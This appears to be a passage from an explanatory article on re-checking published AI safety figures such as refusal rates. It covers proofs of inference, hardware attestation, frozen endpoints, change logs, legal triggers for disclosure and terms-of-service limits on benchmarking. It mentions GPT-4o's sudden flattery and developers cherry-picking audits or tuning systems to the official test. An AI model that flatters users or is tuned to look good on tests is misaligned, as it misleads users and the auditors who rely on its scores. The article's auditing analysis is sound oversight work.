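| Lightweight protocol | Llama 2, 7 billion | Under 0.01 seconds | 3.4 MB | 0.012 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

The models and hardware differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. *NanoZK* (2026) takes another approach and proves each layer of a model separately. The proofs for each half of a layer are under 4 kB, but this result comes from tests on very small models.

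Solberg puts the cost of one Sable proof at 6.4 cents. For a model of that size, proving all 2,500 responses in the first group's test would cost about $160, occupy one GPU for 64 hours and produce more than 300 gigabytes of proofs. The proofs would also reveal part of the model, because Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, the number produced by eight tests of this size, would reveal enough of a closed model's weights to defeat secrecy. Sable therefore suits open-weight models for now.

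These systems also prove something different from what a refusal rate measures. Sable replaces the usual arithmetic with whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one right answer. The whole-number model's most likely next token matched the original's in 86.3% of positions, so a proof about the whole-number model supports the 92% claim only if the first group tested that version too. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and by default each proof covers a single token, the most likely one after the preceding text. The first group sampled at temperature 1, so such a proof could not confirm that the group's responses came from the model's real probabilities.

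In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial APIs, the provider commits to the weights when it publishes the model, before making any proof. The commitment could then serve as a permanent identifier, since two proofs that refer to the same commitment come from the same weights. The provider would have to store about 32 bytes for each parameter, or 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion.

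The lightweight protocol is fast because the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation and the checker examines only one path of neurons through the network. A small falsification elsewhere could go unnoticed. TOPLOC instead hashes features of those intermediate numbers. According to Solberg, a checker who has the weights can then run the model and test whether the numbers roughly agree. This works for someone checking a company that hosts open-weight models, or for an auditor the provider has trusted with its weights, but not for the second group in the opening case.

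None of these proofs covers a classifier unless the provider also proves the classifier's calculation.

### Proof of identity and proof of the claim

Suppose attestation shows that every layer is the same in June as in March. The 92% may still be wrong, because the first group may have used a poor judge or made a mistake in its code. But the second group can now rule out one explanation of its 88%. With the invented figures used earlier for Bayes' rule, a failed re-check left a 26% chance that the claim was wrong. Ruling out a change completely raises that to

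$$\frac{0.080}{0.080 + 0.075 + 0.025} \approx 44\%.$$

Attestation adds little in this example because a good change test had already raised the figure to 41%. It adds far more when the available test can't detect changes in the relevant layer, as with the test that sends only the letter "x", after which the figure was 27%.

A provider can also attest the evaluation itself. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor loads encrypted test questions and code into a trusted environment, and the provider loads the encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, questions and code, and a public log stores the statement. Users who later query the model in a trusted environment receive evidence that links the response they get to the audited model and its score.

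The researchers tried this with a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7 because it leaves out the cost of the trusted environment. The researchers expect hardware with protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

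Their design lets a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that one came from the other. The attestation does not show that the two models behave the same way. In their tests, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full model 58.9%, so a calibration error measured on the compressed model would be a poor guide to the full model's.

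Attestation also can't correct a flawed test. If the judge is a list of refusal phrases, the hardware will certify whatever number the list produces. Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and publish only the best. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its developer runs 20 tests with 500 new prompts in each. The best result will average about 92.5%, and its certificate will be valid. To prevent this, a regulator or customer has to specify the test beforehand or require the developer to disclose every run.

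### Simpler measures

Attestation and proofs can show that the March system has gone, but they can't bring it back. A provider could preserve access through a *frozen research endpoint*, a copy of the evaluated configuration, with its prompt and classifiers, that researchers could query for a stated period. To save computing time, the provider could open the endpoint for one week every three months. The second group could compare the endpoint's responses with those saved in March, then repeat the refusal test. The endpoint would retain old vulnerabilities, so the provider would have to limit access. Its results also wouldn't show what customers get in June.

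Preserving the weights costs less than keeping the model running, because a stored file doesn't occupy any GPUs. After the model is retired, the provider or a trusted archive could load the file again to settle a dispute. But nobody could reproduce Fable 5's refusal rate, for example, from its weights without a record of its classifiers.

A content hash like Replicate's identifies whatever files the provider includes in it. A dated log of changes to prompts and classifiers does not restore earlier versions, but the second group could use it to check whether anything relevant changed between March and June, if the log is complete.

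| Measure | Refusal rate | Calibration | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-hashed version | Yes, if the hash covers the prompt and classifiers and the version stays available | Yes, with the same settings and availability | Yes, under the same conditions as for refusals |
| Frozen endpoint | Yes, while it is open | Yes, if it still returns the same kind of confidence figure | Yes, even after the provider repairs the public version |
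| Preserved weights | Only for the model without its safeguards | Yes, with the original prompt and software | Only for attacks on the model itself |
| Log of changes | Shows whether the two results are comparable | Helps if it also lists changes to weights and precision | Can confirm the date of a repair |
| Attestation | Shows whether the system is the same, if it covers the classifiers | Shows whether the system is the same | Shows whether the safeguards are the same, if it covers them |
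| Proof of inference | Shows that the model gave the responses, if it covers sampling | Shows that the committed model gave the answers | Shows that the model gave the forbidden answer, but not which filters were running |

For most refusal claims, a frozen endpoint with a good change log would help a second group more than a proof of inference would, because the endpoint and log together cover the classifiers and allow a new measurement. They require trust in the provider, though an attested frozen endpoint would require less.

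### What the law counts as a change

According to Ristea and Mavroudis's summary of the EU's AI Act, providers have to document a model's architecture, training and data governance. Models in high-risk uses, or with what the Act calls systemic risk, also need risk assessments and continuing audits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models covers documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates. These rules rest on the assumption that an audit stays informative until the provider declares a change, so their effectiveness depends heavily on which changes the provider has to declare.

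Abraham and Bucknall find that the EU rules give little guidance on this. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for a substantial modification, based on the amount of computing used, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and doesn't address many changes to the layers around the model. A new line in the system prompt could halve the refusal rate without meeting such a threshold, because adding it requires no training.

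California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses the idea of a substantial modification. Ristea and Mavroudis read it as requiring developers to disclose and justify such modifications. This would help the second group only if a retrained classifier counts as a modification of the AI system.

### Three triggers for disclosure

The three triggers that Abraham and Bucknall would use in place of "material change" each carry a duty:

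| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation | The fall from 92% to 88%, if the threshold is below 4 points |
| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation | GPT-4o's sudden flattery |
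| Component | The provider changes a prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log the change within a fixed period | Claude Code's lower default reasoning effort |

The component trigger would be the most useful to someone re-checking a refusal rate, and it needs no threshold, but it would miss accidental changes. Anthropic could not have logged the misrouting of August 2025 when it began, because nobody had decided to make a change, though a drift test might have caught it.

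The thresholds for the other two are hard to set, and Abraham and Bucknall describe theirs as illustrative. Suppose a rule requires a full re-evaluation whenever the refusal rate on 500 fixed prompts moves by 2 points, with one response to each prompt. If 8% of the labels change between two runs of an unchanged system, the difference between the runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{500}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points},$$

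so chance alone will set off the trigger about 11% of the time. A provider that ran this test every week would have to repeat its full evaluation about six times a year without having changed anything. A threshold of 5 points would almost never give a false alarm, but it would usually miss the fall from 92% to 88%. More responses per prompt would make a low threshold workable, at a higher cost.

The rule also has to compare each new version with the one in the published evaluation. Otherwise the provider could make ten changes that each lower the refusal rate by 1 point and never reach a 2-point threshold.

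A provider could also tune its system to the official test while the system's behaviour changed in ways the test doesn't cover. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving private tests to approved outsiders, but accept that this would only reduce the problem.

### Reasons for not announcing a change

Ristea and Mavroudis attribute most unannounced changes to ordinary maintenance, safety improvements, management of computing capacity or gradual releases, rather than to deception or negligence. A provider that discovers a working jailbreak should block it at once, because waiting for a full re-evaluation would leave users exposed. A detailed notice could also help attackers find a variant. A rule can therefore let the provider repair first and report later. The provider could publish a hash of the log entry on the day of the repair and the entry itself after three months. The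 second group would then know in June that something had changed, and could read what it was when the entry was published.

Confidentiality is a fair concern too, because a system prompt or classifier may contain commercial secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. A hash can again show that the text has changed without revealing it. Imamura notes that a hash protects only material that outsiders can't guess. If most of a prompt has leaked, someone could try likely edits until one produced the same hash, so the provider should add a long random string before hashing.

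Cost is harder to deal with. Every frozen endpoint takes computing capacity from paying customers, and Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist triggers because these would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and limit quick changes. A provider that adjusts its routing many times a day would also fill a log with entries nobody reads, but it could record routine changes in daily summaries and give separate notice of those that might affect refusals. Aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, which suggests that such duties are compatible with a changing product, though the risks and the pace of change differ.

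### Permission to test

Even a fully documented system is hard to re-check if the contract forbids re-checking. Abraham and Bucknall report that the terms of service at six of nine developers restrict benchmarking or may do so. Of these six, only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, prohibiting access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which a provider could plausibly apply to benchmarking. The host Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

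The count of six therefore combines one clear restriction with five possible ones. Anthropic used a clause of this kind in July 2025, when it withdrew OpenAI's access to its API, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But a researcher who depends on API access may not want to risk losing it, especially if the test involves sending hundreds of harmful requests.

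Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. If researchers had to give notice before testing, a provider could treat their accounts differently, so the notice should come afterwards. A strict ban on commercial aims could exclude paid auditors, who are among the people most likely to re-check a provider's claims.
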